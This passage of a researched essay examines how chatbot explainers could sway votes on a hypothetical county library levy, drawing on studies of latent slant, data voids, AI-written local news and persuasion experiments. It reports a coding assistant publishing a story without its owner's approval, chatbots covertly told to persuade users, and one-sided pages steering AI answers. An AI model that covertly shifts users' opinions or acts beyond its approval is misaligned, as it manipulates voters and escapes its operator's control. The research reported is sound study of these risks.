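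If opinions on the library levy follow a bell curve and voters split about evenly, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations would move roughly 5.6% of readers from one side to the other. If all 640 of the county's likely chatbot users read a default explainer, about 36 votes would change, less than half of the 80 needed to produce a tie. Fewer than 640 people would ask about the levy, but their opinions might be easier to move than opinions about strikes, which most adults have held for years.

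### Which way would a levy explainer lean?

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that a model's answers to general political questions poorly predict how it treats a specific proposal. For example, a model that gives liberal answers to general questions may not favour a tax for a library.

Barmettler first gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer. All of them fell in a narrow range to the left of parliament's average. He then had nine leading models vote Yes or No on 48 Swiss referendums, using summaries from the official booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. The other eight mostly voted closest to centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

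Two models seemed to lean mainly against change, voting No at similar rates whether a Yes would have been progressive or conservative. Grok 4.20 voted No on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%. Mistral's model was also consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4, so a chatbot might lean differently for English and Spanish speakers in the same county.

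A one-word vote is very different from an explanation, and a model that votes No might still describe a proposal fairly. But the results make it risky to assume that every explainer would favour the levy. Even a consistent bias against change would not clearly favour either side, because a Yes vote keeps the library's main source of income going and a No vote prevents a new tax. Either could count as the status quo, depending on the baseline the model selects.

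### Writing with a slanted assistant

People also encounter AI text while writing, as when a resident drafts a post about the levy and her software suggests how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, that tested suggestions researchers had deliberately slanted. The results are therefore evidence about how slant affects people, but not about how much slant models have by default.

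Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with AI suggestions in favour of it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

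The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's opinions changed. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, but the control group's did not.

Half a point is almost five times the effect of the default history summaries. An explainer would probably shift views by less than half a point, because reading one is closer to reading a list of arguments than to seeing suggestions while typing. In the first experiment, another group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing, and their views shifted less than those of people who saw the suggestions as they typed.

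Researchers had slanted the suggestions on purpose, yet about three-quarters of the people who got them called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A resident would be even less likely to notice a milder slant in an answer about a levy, especially if she had no other account to compare it with.

### Do warnings make readers more careful?

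The evidence is mixed on whether warnings help. In the second writing experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had more success with a specific warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held what most economists consider a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to persuade, so this study didn't test latent slant either.

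Among people who got no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views, along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (margin of error from 16% to 40%). A milder warning without the material on Altman cut persuasion by 23%. People who got the strong warning wrote and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot instead of ignoring it.

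In DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, a general notice had no measurable effect. It warned that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should not treat them as definitive sources. Its estimated effect was 0.017 standard deviations, compared with 0.223 for the strong partisan warning. Chatbots usually carry general notices like this one.

The partisan warning would be hard to adapt to a library levy. Its author would need to know which way the explainer leans, and judging by the Swiss referendums, that probably varies by model. Many residents don't see a library levy as a contest between parties. Even the strong warning left nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect in place.

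The chatbot was arguing for the economists' view, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a belief that most economists reject. A resident who distrusts an explainer might likewise dismiss the correct figure of $75 along with the slant.

### Every summary selects

Latent slant may just be another name for summarising. The area chair who assessed an earlier draft of Alessa and colleagues' paper made a version of this objection. The researchers had assumed that a summary should weight every part of an interview equally, but the area chair argued that if all parts were equally valid, there would be no point in summarising.

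Anyone describing the levy's cost must choose a unit and a baseline, and $75 a year is as much a choice as $1.75 a month. Human writers make the same choices, often on purpose. The committee of library supporters has good reason to put the $1.75 on its mailer. A useful assessment of an explainer therefore compares its lean with that of whatever the voter would otherwise have read.

Without the explainer, a voter in the invented county might have read only the ballot title and the committee's mailer, both of which probably lean Yes. An explainer that also leans Yes, but gives the full $75 and mentions the reserve, would give her a more balanced picture than those two did. If a good local weekly had covered the budget meetings, the same explainer could be worse than what she would otherwise have read. And if she would otherwise have read nothing and left the question blank, even a mild lean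 might decide how she votes.

One advantage of human slant is that readers can often see where it comes from. A voter knows what the Friends of the Library want, so she can discount their mailer. The bias-warning experiment suggests that people resist a message more when they think its source is against them. An explainer looks like neutral reference material, so a weak slant in it could conceivably influence the voter more than a strong slant in the mailer, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

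Opponents can also answer a mailer, because they can read it. A newspaper can print a letter from the taxpayers' group that objects to the paper's baseline, and Wikipedia keeps a public record of who changed an article and how. If residents keep reading in a chatbot's answers that the levy costs $1.75 a month, the taxpayers' group may never find out.

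## Who supplies the facts when few sources exist

A chatbot's answer about the library levy can also be biased by its sources. For many local questions, a chatbot can find only a few pages, often written by people who want the measure to pass or fail. This matters for the argument's fifth premise, that residents get answers built from the same few documents, so errors and bias push them in the same direction.

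### What a data void is

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) define a data void as a search term for which the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. A ballot question is a data void when so little reliable material about it is online that whoever publishes on it can determine the answers. A search engine still has to return something, so it puts weak pages at the top that would rank low on a popular topic. In their full report from the research institute Data & Society, they note that fewer than 3% of Bing queries go past the first page of results.

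Suppose a resident asks a chatbot what would happen to the library if the levy failed. The chatbot's search finds three pages. One is the county's legal notice, which gives the tax rate and the dates. The other two belong to the committee of library supporters, which warns on both that the library would close on evenings and weekends. The chatbot answers that the library will close on evenings and weekends if the levy fails.

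The answer now states the committee's prediction as fact. The prediction also appears to have two sources, although the same people wrote both. The answer leaves out the library's $300,000 reserve because none of the three pages mentions it.

On an ordinary results page, the resident would have seen the committee's name beside two of the three links and might have noticed how little there was to read. A chatbot usually links to its sources too, but she has to open them to learn who wrote them, and even that doesn't always help. States United mentions an early 2026 study for The New York Times that found Google's AI summaries frequently cited sources that didn't support them.

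The chatbot may also get questions that none of the three pages covers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two small models received material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Unsupported claims are therefore easy to reduce, at least in these models, but few residents would think to add that sentence.

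### Why a national issue is different

For a proposed national tax cut, a chatbot can find both parties' claims, official cost estimates, fact-checks and dozens of news stories. If one campaign gets the cost wrong, many other pages will contradict it. This check works even with biased sources, as long as they disagree.

The best evidence for this comes from far outside local politics. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 34 answers, or 8%, referred to a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Three prompts covered broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and the other ten covered narrow claims. All 34 references seem to have come from the narrow prompts. If they had been spread evenly across all 13 prompts, about eight would have come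 from the broad ones.

That is a small test, and the researchers repeated the same prompts many times, so the 34 references aren't 34 independent pieces of evidence. But the researchers noticed that several chatbots supported the same false claims in response to the same prompts. They thought it unlikely that different chatbots would invent the same falsehood, and suspected the cause was a shared lack of good sources. If the researchers are right, a resident who checks ChatGPT's answer about the levy against Copilot's may not be getting a second opinion.

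The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more of these citations when it asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports in *Talking points* that 18% of the answers cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state. Even neutral questions produced such citations 11% of the time. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many as questions about refugees, which he suggests may be due to gaps in the available material. If this guess is right, even a famous subject can have data voids on particular points.

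Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single page can be enough to get its content into a chatbot's answer on a sparsely covered topic, usually without a warning to the user. A foreign government is unlikely to care about a library levy, but the local people who do care face far less competition from other sources than a foreign government does when it publishes about Ukraine.

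A local newspaper story may not give a chatbot the missing facts either. Anchor Change, in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, points out that several major news organisations have blocked AI companies from collecting their articles, so chatbots have to rely on sources that haven't. If the county's only weekly did the same, a chatbot couldn't read its story on the levy, even though any resident could.

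### The county and the committee

The county wants the levy to pass because it wants the money. But it knows more about the library's finances than anyone else, and its officials would be embarrassed, or worse, if they published a false tax rate. Its figures are therefore likely to be right, and any bias will probably come from what it leaves out.

Many states bar local governments from spending public money to campaign for a ballot measure but let them publish information about it. The two are hard to separate. A fact sheet about leaking school roofs is information, but in the school levy experiment a similar list of repairs was enough to move many people to Yes.

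Governments have begun to write with AI in mind. The State of Georgia (2026) announced in January that its web office had moved from search engine optimisation (writing pages so that search engines rank them highly) to "generative engine optimization" (writing them to appear in AI answers). The office wanted to help people find public services, which is a sensible aim. A county that did this well would also make its own account of the levy easier for a chatbot to find.

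Campaigns are doing the same, though mostly for candidates. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes campaigns adding question-and-answer pages and fuller policy positions to their websites because of chatbots. But the political news site NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists about six months before the midterms and found that most groups had done little or nothing. One exception was American Bridge, a liberal group that had started publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form chatbots could search more easily. Its president, Pat Dennis, said that nobody had worked out a standard approach yet.

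There is some evidence that this work helps. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* covers a study of Georgia's US Senate race, in which chatbots repeatedly cited Jon Ossoff's campaign pages on the issues. The study's explanation was that the pages were detailed and clearly labelled. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study from an AI-marketing company, so both had a commercial reason to find that campaign websites matter.

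In the same study, chatbots mostly cited news coverage, which limits how much a Senate campaign can influence their answers through its own website. A library levy may get no news coverage, and then the campaign committee's page could easily be the most detailed source online.

Money probably matters less here than in advertising. Companies do sell this kind of help, and Quorum's *Own the AI Answer* is a sales pitch for it to coalitions that campaign on issues. A developer fighting a zoning referendum could afford it. But a retired librarian with a free website and a spare afternoon might do just as well where nobody else has published anything.

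### The side with no website

In the New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, cautioned that current AI tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. The same should be true of the two sides of a ballot measure. Suppose the taxpayers' group opposes the levy because of the $300,000 reserve, but has only printed a leaflet and sent someone to speak at the budget hearing. A chatbot that finds no organised opposition online might tell residents that none exists.

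When a chatbot has sources for only one side of a debate over a local levy, it could try to be fair by supplying the other side itself. It would probably write that opponents may worry about higher taxes, since people who oppose levies usually do. That argument is weaker than the one the opponents actually make, and a resident who read it would think she had heard both sides.

Gehrke's *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* reports that when AI search tools covered controversies about Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate, they regularly drew on Fox News and the Free Beacon and had little from her campaign or its allies in response. Right-leaning sources appeared about a third as often for her opponent, James Talarico. Gehrke doubts that there were significantly fewer negative stories about Talarico, and thinks that right-wing sites put less effort into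 getting those stories into AI search, or had less success. He is a consultant looking at one race, so this is suggestive at best.

The No side can also have the advantage. If the library publishes only the legal notice and one angry resident writes a long blog post about librarians' salaries, the post may shape the AI's answers.

### Partisan sites that look like local papers

Some websites pose as local newspapers in order to influence elections. Critics call them "pink slime", after a processed beef filler. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted at least 1,265 of these sites, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers. The comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it leaves out weeklies, which make up most American newspapers. Still, a search for a town's news is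 likely to turn up a site named after the town.

The owners of these networks want to sway voters, but according to NewsGuard, the networks often give readers little or no information about their political agenda. Such networks exist on both political sides. Days before the 2026 midterms, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted key US House races. ChatGPT included them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. So AI companies can keep at least some of these sites out of their answers, and a voter's exposure depends partly on which product she uses.

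These networks seem to choose their targets for national reasons. Axios found that 45% of the sites in the 2024 count targeted places in swing states. A library levy in a safe county is an unlikely target. There seems to be no count of fake local sites set up to influence a single town or county measure.

### Local newsletters without local reporters

AI-written newsletters are much more likely to reach a small county. The best-known network, Good Daily, had spread to 355 towns and cities by January 2025, according to Nieman Lab's *The nearly full list of Good Daily’s AI-generated local newsletters* (2025). One man ran it from New York. KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025) reports that the newsletters used the same branding and the same seven testimonials from supposed readers. In Indiana, the Limestone Post found that a satisfied reader called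 "Randy K." seemed to live in both Bloomington and Terre Haute, and that he also appeared on the newsletter for Bloomington, Illinois.

After this publicity, 6AM City, a company that publishes local newsletters, bought Good Daily and hired its founder. Owens, who writes a newsletter about the media business, reports that 6AM City now operates in more than 400 markets. It uses AI to start daily newsletters for pennies a day, without hiring editors at first, in towns as small as 20,000 people, the population of the invented county. The company hopes the newsletters will eventually support a network of community editors.

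Patch, which also employs reporters, has sent AI newsletters to far more places. Axios' *Patch scales to 30,000 U.S. communities with AI newsletters* (2025) describes how the company matched town names to publishers it had vetted, because AI models tend to mix up towns that share a name. Warren St. John, who runs Patch, told the journalism magazine CJR that readers still complain several times a week about getting news from the wrong Springfield. A resident would probably notice a story about an unfamiliar high school, but might not notice that a tax rate came from another Springfield's levy.

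The lowest-quality sites publish AI text with almost no human oversight and don't clearly disclose it. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues had identified 3,006 of these sites by March 2026 in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. Their list covers 16 languages and many kinds of site, so it is a poor guide to how many pose as local news in the US.

Most of these publishers want subscribers or advertising revenue and have no reason to care whether the levy passes. But a newsletter without reporters has to get its facts from someone else. If the committee of library supporters sends out a press release and an automated newsletter summarises it, a chatbot's search will find what looks like an independent local source. The committee would then have three pages instead of two. No study seems to have measured how often this happens.

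### AI summaries of public meetings

Software that covers public meetings is more promising, because it can add facts that nobody had published. Nicholas De Leon, a Consumer Reports journalist, uses such software in his spare time for Tucson Daily Brief, an Arizona news site he built. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026) explains his method. His software transcribes a meeting's streamed audio and drafts a report from the transcript. De Leon checks the draft against the transcript, then edits and approves it. A report on the Tucson City Council credits both the model that drafted it and the person who edited it.

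In Maine, the company Civic Sunlight uses AI to cover town meetings. CJR reports that the company is planning pilots in larger cities in Ohio, Massachusetts and Texas. Other services supply only archived meetings and transcripts. Red Tape Recordings' *Coverage* page lists 3,269 archived meetings from 2,325 governments, 2,798 of them with transcripts. That averages about 1.4 meetings per government, while a county board may meet twice a month. If the levy came up at four budget hearings, such an archive would probably contain at most one of them.

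There seems to be no formal audit of AI meeting summaries, so the evidence of errors is anecdotal. De Leon says his transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names. In a Putnam County, West Virginia, transcript on Red Tape Recordings' *Browse meetings* page, a speaker listing AI products appears to mention "open AI collude", presumably OpenAI and Claude. A reader can work out that error, but if the software transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" in a sentence about the levy, checking the draft against the transcript won't catch it, because the transcript contains the same error.

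De Leon's worst mistake involved a feature about proposed school closures, which a coding assistant published without his specific approval. The story included a school that the district had already taken off its list. He withdrew it and put a new version at the same address, without a note telling readers that the first version was wrong. He now requires the assistant to get his explicit approval before it changes anything readers can see.

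Even a perfect transcript leaves out a lot. When an official tells a board to look at page 12 of the budget, the transcript doesn't include the number on that page. BetaNYC, a civic technology group, publishes records of New York City Council hearings. Its *NYC Council hearing transcripts* page lists 45 documents that accompanied one October 2026 hearing, which lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers. BetaNYC advises people to check the video before they quote anyone.

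A transcript also contains only what people chose to say at the hearing. If no one mentions the library's reserve, a summary of the transcript can't include it, but a reporter could ask about it. When De Leon wanted to know whether Costco was coming to a suburb of Tucson, he used AI to help write the story, but he himself contacted the town, the developer and Costco.

City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) raises a related concern about AI replacing people at public meetings. City Bureau, a nonprofit that trains and pays residents to document such meetings, built its first AI feature for the people who attend. There is still a case for automated coverage, because the realistic alternative for most small meetings is that no reporter attends. But it also matters who pays for the summary. A county that summarised its own budget hearing would have an interest in the levy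 it had proposed.

### Are the official documents enough?

One could reply that voters and chatbots don't need any of these suppliers, because official documents are online for nearly every measure. The county has to publish a legal notice, and it usually also posts the resolution and the budget. A chatbot that read all three could give a good answer.

An AI system has to find the facts before it can explain them. Systems seem to do this fairly well for questions about voting procedure, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that officials and civil society groups had produced most of the sources the models cited. The researchers urge both groups to keep their pages up to date and open to the programs that collect material for AI systems. But while every state has an office whose job is to explain how to vote, few counties have anyone to explain a levy, and the resolution may be a scanned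 document in the middle of a long agenda.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) finds that retrieval failures cluster around very local details and little-known names. Sometimes the chatbot answers from a different story on a similar subject, so a question about the levy could return a correct account of the next county's library tax. Models can do badly even on places that people write about constantly. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), researchers asked five models about restaurants in five large American cities, and on average 31.1% of the places they named matched no real local establishment in the researchers' database.

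Even if the chatbot finds the documents, they may not be impartial. The county board's resolution usually opens with the board's reasons for wanting the levy, and the ballot text may argue for it too, as it did for the East Contra Costa fire tax. California law requires the county lawyer's analysis of a county measure to be impartial, and voters there can also read arguments from both sides. But the lawyer works for the county, and the argument against appears only if somebody submits one. Nobody seems to have studied how impartial local ballot texts are in practice.

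The library's budget is probably the least slanted document, since nobody wrote it to win the vote. A chatbot that read it could instantly calculate how long the reserve would replace the old levy's income. But it would have to fetch the budget and pick out the reserve from the other figures, and nothing in the legal notice or the committee's pages would lead it to do so.

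## What explainers do to voters' knowledge and choices

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on AI and voters. In persuasion experiments, they tell a chatbot which side to take and measure how much it sways people. In information experiments, they give a chatbot reliable documents, tell it to answer questions, and measure what people learn and how they vote. A resident who asks what the library levy would do is much more like the participants in the information experiments. But the persuasion experiments have produced the largest effects, including one on a state ballot measure, and their results are easy to mistake for the effect of an ordinary explainer.

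### A chatbot that argued about psychedelic drugs

In November 2024, Massachusetts voted on Question 4, which would have legalised and regulated certain psychedelic drugs. In the week before the election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 501 people discuss the measure with a chatbot (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Before the conversations, the researchers explained the measure and asked each person to rate their position from 0 (strongly No) to 100 (strongly Yes) and explain why they held it.

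Strong opponents, who gave a number below 20, then talked to either a chatbot that argued for Yes or a control chatbot. Strong supporters, who gave a number above 80, talked to either a chatbot that argued for No or the control. Everyone in between talked to a chatbot that argued for either Yes or No, and this group had no control.

| Position beforehand | People | Comparison | Difference afterwards | Margin of error |
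|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Yes chatbot against control | +14.8 points | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| In between | 193 | Yes chatbot against No chatbot | +22.7 points | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strong supporters | 209 | No chatbot against control | −5.6 points | −8.9 to −2.3 |

The 22.7-point figure is the gap between people who heard opposite arguments. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points. Smithsonian Magazine gives the average shift as roughly 10 to 14 points, which is about right for the strong opponents and the middle group but too high for the strong supporters.

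The same team found a much smaller effect in the 2024 presidential race. Among 2,306 Americans, those who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked to a pro-Trump one ended up only 2.9 points apart. In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the team suggests that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. If so, voters should be easier to influence on a library levy, because most have heard almost nothing about it. However, the gap between rival chatbots was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where voters presumably knew the main candidates fairly well too, so voters may just be unusually hard to influence in an American presidential race.

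The conversations about Question 4 also affected some related opinions. In the middle group, people who heard the Yes arguments ended up 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than those who heard the No arguments. Their views on cannabis, which Massachusetts voters had legalised in 2016, did not measurably differ. This fits the idea that settled opinions are harder to move.

Two reviewers noted that the chatbots gave accurate information on both sides of Question 4. Two sets of largely true statements therefore left similar people almost 23 points apart, which is strong evidence that the choice of facts matters. But the researchers had told each chatbot to choose facts that favored one side, which nobody tells an ordinary explainer to do.

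### Why the arguments worked

Most of the chatbots' persuasive effect seems to have come from their use of facts. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence, and the gap between the rival chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2. In Poland it fell from 9.9 to 2.2. One reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* called the no-facts instruction "extremely lobotomizing", because it also told the chatbot not to use critical thinking. Some of the drop may have come from the conversation being worse in general.

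Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. When the researchers told a chatbot in Poland to make arguments that would appeal to voters in general, its effect didn't change significantly. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages and interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic text. So a search summary that gives every resident the same few sentences could be about as influential as a long chat.

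These effects are large by the standards of political campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They also describe a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, covering nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues, in which the most persuasive chatbot set-up moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average. The same set-up made the chatbot less accurate.

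### What the reviewers doubted

The reviewers mostly accepted that the chatbots had persuaded people, but one doubted that the results would carry over to real campaigns. People who join survey panels and agree to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to what it tells them. Lin and colleagues conceded that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge. This objection is weaker for the library levy, because residents who want to know about it open the chatbot themselves.

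The same reviewer worried about small groups and the number of statistical tests, since running dozens of tests will produce some seemingly impressive results by chance. Lin and colleagues at first disagreed that they needed to correct for this, but later did so. All three results in the table remained significant after the correction, but some weaker ones did not, such as the strong opponents' shift on drug legalisation in general.

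The evidence that the effects last is weaker. Lin and colleagues followed up only the presidential experiment, and reported that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. They calculated this by comparing each person's immediate change with their later one. If the 16% of participants who didn't return for the follow-up lost the whole effect, the figure would fall to about a quarter. A direct comparison of the groups at follow-up also gave about a quarter, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no lasting effect. A lasting effect matters for the levy only if voters read the explainer long before they vote.

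Nobody knows how the participants voted. Lin and colleagues told them before the election that the chatbots had been trying to persuade them, so that the research wouldn't influence the result. That was the right thing to do, but it means the only evidence is what people said they thought or would do.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and voice input, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,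 but only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a Yes vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote 1 percentage point in the intended direction (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it 21 points.

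Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because conversations rarely gave the chatbot an opening for it. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in that group had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. A company that wanted to promote library levies would have the same trouble reaching people who never ask about them.

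A resident who asks about the levy has already raised the subject, so this protection doesn't apply to her. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that fits her situation better. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account of the pros and cons and others a more positive one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The initial effect is close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's default history summaries, and is probably the best available estimate of how a mild, unannounced lean affects someone who is already reading about a subject.

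### A chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures

The most relevant experiment on voter information tested BallotBot. In October 2024, Ash and colleagues assigned each of 1,463 Californians to one of three ballot measures: Proposition 32 (a higher minimum wage), Proposition 33 (more local power to control rents) or Proposition 36 (tougher penalties for some drug and theft crimes). Half of the participants got the official voter guide's text on their measure, and the other half got BallotBot, which drew its answers from the same text.

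Everyone then took a five-question quiz with their guide or chatbot open and earned $0.20 for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two. The other three were about details later in the text, such as the share of Californians who live in places that already have rent control.

| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions right | 82.1% | 81.2% |
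| In-depth questions right | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Very sure of a wrong in-depth answer | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Opened information on another measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Questions right a week later, without guide or chatbot | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| Said they voted on the measure | 85.0% | 84.3% |

Only the differences on in-depth questions, false confidence and other measures are statistically significant. BallotBot users did 18% better on in-depth questions, making less than half as many errors, and answered them about seven seconds faster.

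Much of this was looking up answers rather than learning them. In about 35% of the 6,805 recorded exchanges, people pasted the quiz question straight into BallotBot. This helps explain why BallotBot users did no better than the guide group a week later, when they had to answer from memory. They also gave no better reasons for how they planned to vote. But a voter who asks about a levy while filling out her mail ballot only has to remember the answer for a few minutes.

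The drop in false confidence is less impressive than it looks. The share of wrong answers fell by 56%, and the overconfidence measure fell by about the same proportion, so BallotBot may have made people wrong less often without making them less sure of their wrong answers. A resident who gets a wrong tax rate from a worse explainer could be just as sure of it.

In 11% of exchanges, BallotBot told the user that the information wasn't in its documents. Such responses are useful in a local explainer, since a county's documents leave out far more than California's voter guide does.

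### Did BallotBot change votes?

Ash and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on how people voted, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. After the election, BallotBot users were more likely than guide users to say they had voted Yes on each of the three measures, by 1.0 percentage point on Proposition 32, 8.6 on Proposition 33 and 9.0 on Proposition 36. Each comparison covers only 218 to 262 people, so the margins of error are 11 to 13 points either way.

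Averaging the three estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a shift of about 5.6 points towards Yes, with a range from roughly −1 to 13. This calculation is crude because it assumes that BallotBot would push votes the same way on three very different measures. The range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide many close elections. A study would need about 3,000 voters on a single measure to reliably detect a 5-point difference.

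The result is also hard to apply to a county library levy. Both groups had access to an impartial analysis and arguments from each side, which a small county may not provide. The comparison shows how a chatbot differs from a good voter guide, but residents of the invented county may have no guide. The sample was also young, with an average age of 38, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one. In the guide group, 66% of voters said they had supported Proposition 32, which got 49% statewide.

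### An AI voter guide and a British voting tool

A separate team tested a chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia's data with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), users rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party. Stanford Impact Labs reports that chatbot users chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than did a comparison group using their preferred source of election information.

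These results look better than BallotBot's, but the two experiments measured different things. Users can rate an inaccurate answer as accurate, and an intention to vote is weaker evidence than a report of having voted. Ash and colleagues found no effect on reported turnout. The comparison was also less demanding here, because someone's preferred source might be a social media feed, while BallotBot was compared with an official guide.

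The most interesting result is the improved match between voters' preferences and candidates, which suggests that a good explainer can change votes by helping people act on what they already wanted. A levy vote has no candidates, but a resident can still compare the levy's cost with what a better library is worth to her.

Evidence from Britain concerns an older technology, the voting advice application, which asks people for their opinions on a list of issues and then shows which parties are closest to them. Most of these tools do not use a language model. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2024 general election for *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* In the first, they sent some of more than 3,000 survey participants to one of these tools and tracked them until after the vote. The second was a field experiment with people who had chosen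 to use the tool. Some answered questions about their party preferences just before they saw its advice, and others just after.

Users of the tool became better at identifying which parties were close to their views, and their party preferences moved towards its advice. These effects faded but were still substantial after the election. The tool also affected undecided voters' choices, but it didn't increase turnout. The field experiment suggested that the immediate effects also occur among people who choose to use the tool.

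Germann and colleagues also explain why many earlier experiments found no effect. Researchers had usually checked whether users of a tool switched parties more often than other people. But the advice persuades some people to switch and others to stay, so the average effect on switching can be zero even when the advice matters. When Germann and colleagues analysed their own data the usual way, the effect disappeared. They could find it only because they knew what advice each person had received, or would have received.

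The same problem could affect BallotBot. If its answers moved some people to Yes and others to No, depending on what they asked, the overall vote might hardly change. Researchers would need to compare each person's vote with the answers that person read. However, a voting advice tool gives something close to a recommendation, so it probably affects undecided voters more than a neutral description does.

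### Why points on an attitude scale are not votes

The 14.8 points in Massachusetts are points on a 100-point rating scale, not a percentage of voters. Suppose ten residents rate the levy at 10 out of 100, and an explainer raises each rating to 25. Their average goes up by 15 points, but they will all still vote No. If their ratings had risen from 45 to 60, all ten would probably have switched to Yes.

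The strong opponents in Massachusetts were like the residents who started at 10. According to Lin and colleagues' estimates, an opponent who began at 19 would end up at about 14 on average after the control conversation and 29 after the Yes arguments. Most would presumably still have voted No, though an average can hide a few people who changed their minds completely. Far more people in the middle group were close enough to 50 to switch, but Lin and colleagues published no vote choices for Question 4, so how many would have switched is unknown.

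A reviewer of the presidential experiment objected that a move from 100 to 98 on the scale wouldn't change anyone's vote. Lin and colleagues replied with answers to a separate question about how people would vote that day. On that question, the rival chatbots' effects differed by 3.1 percentage points for Harris's support and 2.2 for Trump's, close to the 2.9-point difference on the scale. In Canada, the gap was 10.0 points on the scale, and 8.4 and 9.8 percentage points in vote choice.

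A given change in opinion doesn't always produce the same change in votes, though. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people by about 12% of the scale but changed the hypothetical vote by 21 points. Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against the proposal, so a supporter who became neutral counted as a lost vote. In a real election, that person might leave the question blank.

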